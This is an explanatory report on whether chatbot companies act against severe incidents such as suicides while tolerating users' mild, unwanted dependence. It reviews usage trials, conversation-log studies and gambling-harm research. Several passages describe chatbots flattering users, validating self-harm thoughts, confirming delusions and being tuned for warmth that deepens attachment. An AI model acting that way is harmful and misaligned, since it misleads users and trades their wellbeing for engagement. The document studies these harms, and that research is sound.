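# Why chatbot companies may prevent severe incidents but tolerate mild user dependence

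## Mild dependence, severe incidents and the claim about incentives

People use AI chatbots to write, study and look things up, and many also talk to them about personal problems. Critics link these personal conversations to harms ranging from deaths to a habit the user would like to cut back.

One of the gravest cases is that of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 16. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) reports that they allege the chatbot validated his thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his death.

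An office worker might talk to the same chatbot for an hour each night, mostly about that day. The worker would like to spend fewer evenings this way but on most nights doesn't manage it. Nothing terrible happens, and the worker still sleeps, goes to work and pays the subscription. No relative will sue over those evenings, and no newspaper will report them.

Critics of the industry often argue that companies have strong reasons to prevent deaths like Raine's but weak reasons to help the office worker, whose habit earns them money.

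### Who makes chatbots and how many people use them

General assistants do many jobs, from drafting letters to writing code. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and SpaceXAI's Grok. Companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi sell a friend, a partner or a character to talk to.

ChatGPT is the largest of the assistants. OpenAI said in December 2026 that about 1.2 billion people use it each week and that it has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one weekly user in twelve. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the subscriber total combines individuals with business accounts. Competition has grown along with the audience, so users who start to find ChatGPT less pleasant can switch to another assistant. Fortune (2026) put ChatGPT's share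 of the chatbot app market at 45.3% early in 2026, down from 69.1% in January 2025, with Gemini at 25.2%.

About half of American adults use chatbots, a quarter use them almost daily, and about 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to 2026 Pew Research Center polling cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026) by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS). In 2025, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 28% did so almost daily.

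Most of that emotional use happens outside companion apps. JCOTS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. In another British survey about AI companions, teenagers' favourite was ChatGPT. The commission concludes that lawmakers gain little by treating companion apps as a separate category. The category is still somewhat useful for analysing incentives, because a companion app sells the relationship itself, while customers may pay for a general assistant to get practical help, such as an explanation of a tax form.

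### What the terms mean

A *severe incident* is a death, suicide attempt, psychotic episode, hospitalisation or act of violence linked to chatbot use, though a link does not establish that the chatbot caused it. JCOTS reports that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, but warns that there is so far little population-level evidence that particular design features cause harm.

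*Mild dependence* is habitual reliance on a chatbot, without a crisis, that the user would partly prefer to reduce or that displaces people or skills the user values. "Mild" describes the effect on one person, not the total harm across users.

Hours of use are not enough to tell whether someone is dependent on a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence by how often the teenagers used the chatbot and by what became secondary to it. Among the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), those who considered themselves dependent turned to chatbots several times a day. How often they did so and how their behaviour changed over time seemed more informative than the length of each session. On that evidence, it matters more that the office worker's sessions have become nightly than that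 each lasts an hour.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a similar line in a post of 11 August 2025, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He did not object to people relying heavily on ChatGPT, so long as they are moving toward their own goals and their satisfaction with life rises over the years. He called it bad if a user "wants to use ChatGPT less and feels like they cannot", or if users feel better after each conversation but the relationship leads them, without their knowledge, away from their long-term wellbeing.

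The person who has not noticed the drift is the difficult case, because they will sincerely say that all is well. Participants in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) began by preferring humans to AI for emotional support, and the paper urges platforms to warn new users that their conversations may weaken that preference. If it does weaken, a user's approval in the sixth month is partly a result of the previous five months of use. The definition of mild dependence therefore includes a clause about displaced people and skills, as well as the user's wish to cut back.

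Most official figures also use terms that describe something more serious than mild dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "emotional dependence" for a pattern of intense need, craving and self-deception. OpenAI uses *emotional reliance* to mean attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and found signs of it in about 0.15% of weekly users. The office worker might well not be counted under either definition.

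*Engagement* is how much people use a product, in minutes, messages or sessions. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Someone who asks for a recipe every evening and leaves within two minutes adds little engagement but is fully retained. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and by that measure the office worker counts as a success.

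The *tail* is the few users whom chatbots harm most, and the *bulk* is everyone else they harm, whatever their share of the total. People can move from one group to the other. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as a stand-in for mental health care, describes reliance that built up well before any acute distress, as users turned to the chatbot to ease ordinary discomfort or fill the hours when no therapist was available. A company that wanted to prevent crises could therefore intervene at the moment of crisis or much earlier, when the habit forms. Intervening earlier would help many people who would never have reached a crisis, and it would also affect far more of the company's regular customers.

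### The claim

One testable version of the critics' argument is that companies reduce harms that are visible and costly to them, but tolerate diffuse harms when the behaviour behind them brings in revenue.

Several authors have argued the part of this claim that concerns revenue. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that companies have a financial motive to maximise engagement, and that this motive grows as advertising enters AI assistants. It also argues that, unless regulation stops them, companies will probably keep building excessively agreeable chatbots for as long as agreement keeps people talking. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, list corporate incentives among the reasons AI developers have neglected addiction and the loss of skills.

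*Optimising for Flourishing* complicates the first of these arguments by treating delusional episodes as an extreme result of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the same trait pleases most users and endangers a few, then the severe harm is also tied to revenue, and a company that trains the trait away to prevent crises will help ordinary users too, even if that wasn't its aim. The claim about incentives predicts that companies will look for narrower remedies, such as changing the chatbot's behaviour only when it detects a crisis.

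A company can tolerate a harm without intending it. JCOTS notes that design features can do harm without deliberate intent. For example, a team may try two versions of a feature and keep the one that brings more people back, without anyone deciding that the office worker should lose an evening. *Engagement-Optimized Care* proposes judging companies by whether they recognise such tendencies as foreseeable, mitigate them, and refuse to let the gains in engagement outweigh the risks, which is a more useful test than motive. In this sense, a company tolerates a harm when it could foresee the harm and had an affordable way to reduce it, but left things as they were. OpenAI would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen mild dependence, because in the same August 2025 post Altman wrote that the right response to extreme cases such as delusion was fairly clear, and that the subtler ones were the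 greater worry.

### Four other explanations

Suppose that companies do act against severe incidents and do little about mild dependence. Incentives would explain that, but so would other things.

Companies may focus on severe harms simply because those harms deserve priority. A death, unlike a lost evening, is irreversible, and any safety team has limited staff. Bodies that earn nothing from chatbots rank the harms in the same order, which supports this explanation. The first of the six principles that JCOTS recommends to Virginia's legislators is to mitigate extreme harms for all users, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* observes that California's chatbot law targets acute harms that could occur within a single interaction. But priority explains only why companies would start with crises, not why they would stop there or pass over a remedy for mild dependence that took almost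 no staff time.

Mild harms are also hard to measure. Software can look for a suicidal statement in a single message, but dependence shows only over months and partly outside the chat. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that existing scales for AI dependence did not match what participants said about themselves. Companies are better placed than researchers to measure dependence because they have a record of every visit and can ask users about it. In the same post, Altman wrote that OpenAI has much better ways to measure how it is doing than existed for earlier technologies, since its product can talk to users about their short- and long-term goals. But a company with no plan to manage a harm has little reason to measure it, so a lack of measurement can be a result of tolerating the harm as well as a cause.

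A third possibility is that companies are respecting users' choices. Adults may keep habits that others think unwise, and many would feel insulted if a chatbot limited their use for their own good. Altman described the policy as "treat adult users like adults". This principle covers the user who is content with long nightly talks. It is a poor defence for leaving the office worker without help, because that person has already made a choice and is failing to carry it out. Altman also said that respecting adults sometimes means pushing back to make sure they get what they really want.

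It can be hard to separate a company's respect for users' choices from its commercial interest. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had a warm manner, with the cooler GPT-5. Some users mourned the old model as a lost friend, and the company brought it back after the outcry, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) reported. Either deference to its adult customers or fear of losing them would explain that decision.

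Lastly, much so-called dependence may be ordinary usefulness. People use a map or a search engine every day without being called dependent. JCOTS lists similar uses for chatbots, such as practising a conversation or working through a problem, and OpenAI treats a high rate of return as proof that the product helps. Distress at losing access proves little either way. When ChatGPT went down for more than ten hours in June 2025, TechRadar's writer saw users flock to the site's live coverage, but people would do the same if their email failed. Retention figures cannot confirm the usefulness explanation, however, because they don't distinguish people who return gladly from people who return against their own resolve.

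### Evidence that would separate them

An imaginary case shows where the explanations differ. Chatbots often end a reply with a question, which keeps the conversation going. A company runs an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. In one version, the chatbot stops asking these questions late in the evening. Users who had said they wanted to cut back now do so, and are glad of it. The number of severe incidents does not change, but weekly retention falls by one per cent.

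| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incentives | The company shelves the change until a lawsuit, a law or bad press makes delay expensive. |
| Priority for severe harms | The company launches the change once it is sure that crisis work loses nothing. |
| Difficulty of measurement | The company launches the change, because the test has supplied the missing measurement. |
| Adult choice | The company offers the change as a setting that is easy to find, and leaves the default alone. |
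| Ordinary usefulness | The test comes out differently: users miss the questions, and those who cut back are no better off. |

Records of real launch decisions would therefore be the best evidence, especially where a change helped users but reduced retention. Comparisons between companies would also help. If incentives drive the pattern, a company that depends on advertising or companionship for income should do less about mild dependence than one whose income barely depends on return visits, even when both know equally much about the problem. The rival explanations give no reason to expect that difference. Changes over time would also be useful evidence. If a company acts soon after publicity about everyday overuse, with no new measurement to guide it, then it probably hadn't acted earlier because the problem lacked visibility.

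OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. These reach users who are nowhere near a crisis, so they are some evidence against the claim that companies tolerate mild dependence. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the reminders reduce the time people spend on ChatGPT and whether OpenAI would keep them if retention fell.

The explanations can all be partly true, so evidence is needed to determine how much each one matters. The companies hold most of that evidence. JCOTS found no independent, verifiable safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and outsiders have had to judge largely from what companies publish, what emerges in court and how the products behave.

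## What studies show about everyday dependence on chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a little data from their records, and university researchers have run their own trials. The largest studies measure mild dependence only indirectly, through related things such as hours of use, sadness when access ends, loneliness, and signs of reliance in what people type.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

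OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT in 2025. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), was a randomised trial of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text only, a reserved and professional voice, or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

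Because the trial randomly assigned chatbot versions and prompts, it can support conclusions about their effects. In their revised paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from these experimental conditions.

The researchers did not randomise how long each person talked to ChatGPT, but participants who chose to spend more time with it ended the month lonelier and with less contact with others. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the heaviest users in the trial became significantly more dependent. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, so this pattern comes largely from a small group who used it far more.

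Long conversations with ChatGPT may have left those people less time for their friends. Or people whose friends were away that month may have used ChatGPT heavily because they had more free time. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the trial's other results look experimental but are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. For example, Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users once the analysis controlled for time spent. But participants chose how much time to spend after they had received their version. A voice user and a text user who both talked for ten hours may have had different reasons for staying so long, so random assignment no longer makes them comparable.

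The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants as a whole were less lonely and socialised less at the end, but either change might have happened without chatbots. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 finished. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so a habit that formed in the first few days would count as part of the baseline.

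In the second study, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues in more than three million real ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading them. These cues included a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers then followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. For most of these users, most of the cues appeared in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The cues mostly became rarer or held steady over time, though they became more common for a small group.

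The sample was unusual because it included only users who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The analysis covered only English conversations from late 2024 onward. In a survey of 4,076 users, the heavy users answered much like randomly chosen ones, and only a minority of each group called ChatGPT a friend.

Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use. But emotional language is a poor guide to dependence, so this finding doesn't justify a company in concentrating on those few users. Looking for emotional language would mostly miss an office worker who recounts the day in neutral terms each night, or someone who can no longer write a difficult email without help.

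### What a friendlier chatbot does to its users

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the open model Llama 3.1 joke, claim feelings and show an interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers set the strength with a multiplier between −1 and +1.

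The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. For four weeks, they talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Participants did not find the warm versions any more helpful. Yet when asked each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over, users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher, and their sadness grew faster over the month.

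Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which means enjoying it, from *wanting* it, which means feeling drawn to have it again. The two usually move together, but a gambler may go on wanting to play long after the game has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues estimated both trends for each participant:

- For 45.2%, liking and wanting both rose.
- For 18.1%, both fell.
- For 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell.
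- For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

The 23.0% includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it doesn't show how many users became dependent because a chatbot was warm. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers calculated a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected. To calculate it, they subtracted the share affected in the comparison group from the share affected in the exposed group, then divided 1 by the difference.

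The paper's odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, against 21% of those with a cold one. That is about one more case for every 23 people. The difference grew to one more case for every 11 people when the researchers compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one. Companion apps offer something close to the first combination.

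The evidence for the figure of 23 is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would put the result right at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. Both figures depend on a single weekly question about sadness, and average sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The main analysis also grouped people by whether their trends rose or fell, however slightly. People came to like the cold versions more over time, so fewer of those users could fall into the group whose liking declined. Part of the difference may therefore come from the novelty of a warm chatbot wearing off.

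The researchers also paid participants to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether anyone would have used it more than they wished. The closest test of behaviour came at the end, when participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to those two groups.

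A month with a warm chatbot made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed their feelings with it did slightly worse than those who debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). They were no better or worse off after the month than people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that conversations about feelings may take up time users could have spent on something more useful, which is close to the harm the office worker suffers.

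Among the five versions, attachment peaked at a strength of +0.5, while the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one at about +0.28. These results suggest that a company could reduce mild dependence by making its chatbot less warm, without making it less helpful. The less warm version would make a worse first impression, though, and while users who stayed would come to like it more, some might leave after the first day, before that could happen.

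### How common the mild signs are

Trials show how a chatbot can affect volunteers, but finding out how often worrying patterns occur in ordinary use requires studying ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

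They could see the conversation but not the person's life afterwards. So they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which is to say whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead there. A Claude model rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for distorted beliefs, a mild case might be flattery or a small error that Claude failed to correct. In a moderate case Claude supports a questionable belief, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. The researchers also rated attachment and reliance, which they treat as conditions that make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the work:

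| Measure | A mild case | Mild, share of conversations | Severe, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user sometimes seeks Claude's opinion on values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 |
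| Attachment | Pleasant routines develop, but self-worth does not depend on them | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, the highest rate among the three kinds of severe disempowerment potential. Mild potential for distorted beliefs was more than 20 times as common. The last row matters most for this report's question, because habitual checking by someone who still functions well is very close to mild dependence. Conversations with mild signs of reliance outnumbered severe ones by about 17 to 1.

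That ratio is based on conversations, and one person may have dozens in a week, so it is only a rough guide to the number of people. The ratings also depend on what appears in a single conversation, so they would not capture someone who opens Claude every hour without ever mentioning it. On the other hand, many mild cases are harmless, such as asking whether to send a message, as people ask their friends, or keeping up a pleasant routine.

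The mild ratings are also less reliable than the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation mild when a human saw no sign at all and still be within one level. An earlier filter, which discarded irrelevant conversations, kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs, but the researchers did not check how many mild ones it kept.

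There was much less evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and say so.

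Users' ratings give little warning of harm. People can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on a distorted judgement or against their values, but those who had acted on false beliefs kept approving. Users who rate replies may not be typical, and they tend to rate replies that are unusually good or bad. Even so, a company that judged these conversations by immediate approval would have considered them successful.

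In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why. Users may have grown more willing to raise personal matters, or a different mix of users may have left feedback.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately left some everyday dependence out of their three main measures. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or live by their values. For example, they don't count someone who gains satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars. Someone who valued being able to write unaided might still consider losing that ability disempowering.

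### What OpenAI's weekly figures leave out

OpenAI counts users instead of conversations. In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, so those shares are roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some people more than once.

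Each estimate counts only people above a threshold, so it would stay the same if ten million people went from feeling no attachment to being just below the threshold for it. Such a threshold can exclude most cases. On Anthropic's scale, only about 4% of the Claude conversations with any sign of reliance reached the severe level. If Anthropic had published only that level, reliance would have looked like a problem in one conversation out of 2,500.

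A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people are affected each week. If the same 1.2 million people show heightened attachment every week, a small group has a lasting problem. If different people show it each week, many more will be affected over a year, most of them briefly. OpenAI could distinguish these situations by following users over time.

A company cannot treat every regular user as an emergency, so a high threshold makes sense for finding people in danger. But readers will be misled if they take 0.15% as the share of users with any dependence problem.

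### Whether chatbots make people more or less lonely

Much of the research on everyday use is about loneliness, and some of it finds that chatbots help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the relief was greater than from watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about equal to the relief from talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard. The benefit also appeared in a week-long study.

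The review also describes a six-week study of college students, in which students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with those without one. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults in New York used a chatbot, with less loneliness reported. Even relief that lasts only an evening is valuable to someone who is housebound.

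Longer trials with other comparisons have been less encouraging. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, had first-year university students text daily with either a supportive chatbot or another student they didn't know, while a third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), though the chatbot improved students' mood compared with the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the students had met briefly in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison somewhat favoured the human partners.

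When the same trial ended, students who had used the chatbot were less likely to continue than those who had texted a person, who were the most likely to. This is slight evidence against the idea that people easily become dependent on chatbots.

The largest test so far took place in France in early 2026. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov gives the sample as 12,365 adults. The conversation group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others, and ate more dinners alone. They also found their conversations pleasant, so they would have had no obvious reason to stop.

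Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, this trial had a comparison group that lived as it normally would. The harm may still be very small, because the registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), described a design able to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, and the paper's abstract gives no effect sizes. Participants themselves reported how many days they had complied. The trial also had no group that reflected on personal matters in some other way, such as by keeping a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may prolong rumination in some cases, and a diary might do that too.

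The trial measured the average effect of asking people to start such a habit. People who seek out a chatbot themselves may gain more from it or be more vulnerable, but only observational studies cover them. In a year-long survey of 2,149 adults in four countries, loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for social purposes, and such use predicted later loneliness (PsyPost, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Fewer than half of the participants completed all four rounds. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower wellbeing through reduced human contact. Neither study can rule out a third cause, such as a divorce, that makes people both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

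The findings conflict less than they appear to. A chatbot can ease loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month, especially if that comfort makes calling a friend seem less necessary. The effects also vary substantially with age, attachment style and patterns of use, according to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), so averages hide differences between people.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

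Some of these results resemble addiction, and journalists and plaintiffs use that word. The term is open to objection because addiction normally implies a loss of control and serious damage to a person's life, and frequent use is not evidence of either. Questionnaires with items taken from research on drugs or gambling can make enthusiastic users appear addicted.

Kirk and colleagues found similarities to addiction but also two differences. With drugs, a larger dose usually produces more dependence, whereas the most intensely friendly chatbot put people off. Severe addiction also continues despite harm, while a month of conversations with a friendly chatbot did not measurably harm wellbeing. They think their results are better described as displacement, in which chatbot use takes time from healthier activities. Their sample came from the general population, and they note that more vulnerable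 users may fare worse.

The stronger word may fit a few users. In the Claude conversations with the most severe reliance, Sharma and colleagues found people who asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about running out of messages, and kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. Conversations this extreme are rare, and researchers cannot diagnose anyone from a transcript.

Calling the problem addiction lets a company define it by its most serious symptoms, find the small group of people who have them and direct those people to help. The office worker would not meet that definition and would be right to reject the diagnosis, but would still prefer to have spent some of those evenings differently.

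## Counting harm across all users, with evidence from gambling

Losing evenings to a chatbot is a small harm to one person, but a product with a billion users could cause that harm millions of times. Whether the total exceeds the harm from deaths and breakdowns depends on how many people each affects, how badly, and how much of the harm the chatbot causes. Public health researchers have faced a similar calculation with gambling, which is a close precedent because most customers enjoy it, some gamble more than they would like, and a few lose their homes or their lives.

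### The prevention paradox

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that people at low risk of a disease can account for most of the cases. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which is far more likely when the mother is older. In the figures he used, mothers aged 40 or over had 1,000 of every 100,000 births, and about 14 of those babies had the condition. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000, but they had 78,000 of the births and so about 55 of the cases. A doctor who looked after only mothers aged 40 or over would have missed 87% of cases.

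Researchers now call this observation the *prevention paradox*. Rose himself used the name for one of its consequences, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. Most people who put on a seat belt today would have arrived safely without it. Nobody can identify the people such measures save, so the measures get little credit. A company that made its chatbot slightly less absorbing would have the same problem.

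Rose compared two strategies for prevention. In the high-risk strategy, doctors find the most vulnerable people and protect them. In the population strategy, they try to lower everyone's risk a little. Rose saw merit in the high-risk strategy because people who know they are in danger are motivated to act, and the effort goes to those who gain most from it. But it leaves the causes of the disease in place, and doctors are poor at predicting who will fall ill. A chatbot that changes its behaviour only when it detects a crisis follows the high-risk strategy and has the same weaknesses.

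The population strategy can backfire because each person gains so little that a small side effect can cancel the benefit. Rose cited a trial in which a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in a thousand each year. He therefore wanted stronger evidence for adding something new to people's lives than for removing a recent and unnatural exposure. By that reasoning, a company needs less evidence to drop a feature that prolongs conversations than to add an automated counsellor that interrupts every user.

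### A formula for total harm

Rose's example counts cases of a single condition. Chatbot harms range from a wasted hour to a death, so a count of cases would treat very different things as equal. A better sum is:

Total harm = Σ (number of people × harm per person × share caused by the product)

The Σ means that we multiply the terms in brackets for each level of severity and add the results. The last term, the causal share, is the part of the harm that would disappear if the product were removed.

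Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users with a mild problem, who each lose 2% of a year's wellbeing, and 10 users with a severe problem, who each lose 60%. If the app causes half of the loss in each group, it causes a loss of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 years of wellbeing in the mild group and 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 years in the severe group. Now suppose that most of the mild group would have wasted their evenings watching television anyway, so the app causes only a tenth of their loss. The mild group's total falls to 2 years, which is less than the severe group's 3.

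### Measuring gambling harm in Victoria

The fullest attempt at this sum for gambling is *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016), a study of the Australian state. It began with an online survey of 4,136 people affected by their own gambling or someone else's. Respondents ticked the harms they had experienced on a list of more than 70, which ranged from reduced savings to bankruptcy. They also filled in the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire that classes gamblers as "low-risk" (a score of 1 or 2), "moderate-risk" (3 to 7) or "problem gamblers" (8 or more).

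The researchers then turned 798 of these sets of answers into short descriptions of a person's situation. They asked 786 people to judge six descriptions each. Most raters were members of the public, and 51 were professionals such as gambling counsellors. Raters placed each description on a scale from death to perfect health, with illnesses such as schizophrenia marked on it for comparison. They also imagined having ten years left to live and chose how much of that time they would give up to avoid the situation.

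Browne and colleagues used the two sets of answers to calculate a *disability weight* for each level of gambling. A weight of 0 means no loss in quality of life, and 1 means a state as bad as death. They then multiplied each weight by the number of adults at that level, which they took from a separate survey of 13,554 Victorians.

| Group | Adults in Victoria | Disability weight | Healthy years lost per year | Share of harm |
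|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 391,206 | 0.13 | 51,082 | 50.2% |
| Moderate risk | 122,667 | 0.29 | 35,099 | 34.5% |
| Problem gamblers | 35,415 | 0.44 | 15,494 | 15.2% |

A problem gambler suffered more than three times as much harm as a low-risk one. But low-risk gamblers outnumbered problem gamblers eleven to one, so problem gamblers bore only about 15% of the total harm. Browne and colleagues concluded that policy should aim to reduce gambling problems across the community as well as prevent the clinical condition.

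Some of the study's choices make the severe group's share of harm too small. For example, it left out deaths, because records rarely show what part gambling played in a suicide. Another choice makes the share too large. The study assumed that people who scored zero on the questionnaire had suffered no harm, although 47 of the 118 such people in its own survey had ticked at least one harm.

The study also has no separate estimate of how much of the reported harm was caused by gambling. It relied on gamblers to say which of their problems came from gambling, and someone who drinks heavily and is in debt may not be able to tell.

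### The dispute over mild harms

In *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, the Australian psychologists Delfabbro and King questioned the concepts and methods behind the idea that low-risk gamblers bear the greater burden of harm. They doubted that slight and ruinous harms differ only in amount and can be added together. They suggested counting harm only above some meaningful threshold, and warned that the stigma of gambling may lead raters to exaggerate mild problems.

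Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, made the objection more concrete by sorting the items on the Victorian checklist. Some items record only that a person did one thing instead of another, such as spending less time with loved ones, which is also true of someone who goes to the football alone every week. Others show that the person neglected something important, such as paying a bill. The clearest harms damage another part of life, as when worry about gambling keeps someone awake.

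Of the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often, six were simple substitutions of time or money. Delfabbro and colleagues would keep these items but apply stricter criteria. For example, they would count a reduction in savings only if the gambler called it at least a moderate problem and clearly connected it with gambling.

Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, had already answered part of this. Their raters judged whole descriptions rather than single items, and could say that a situation did not affect quality of life. If the harms were trivial, the weights should have been near zero. Browne and Rockloff accepted that the task's framing might have raised the mild ratings, but thought the bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion. They also agreed that a balanced account should include the benefits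 of gambling, which nobody had yet measured.

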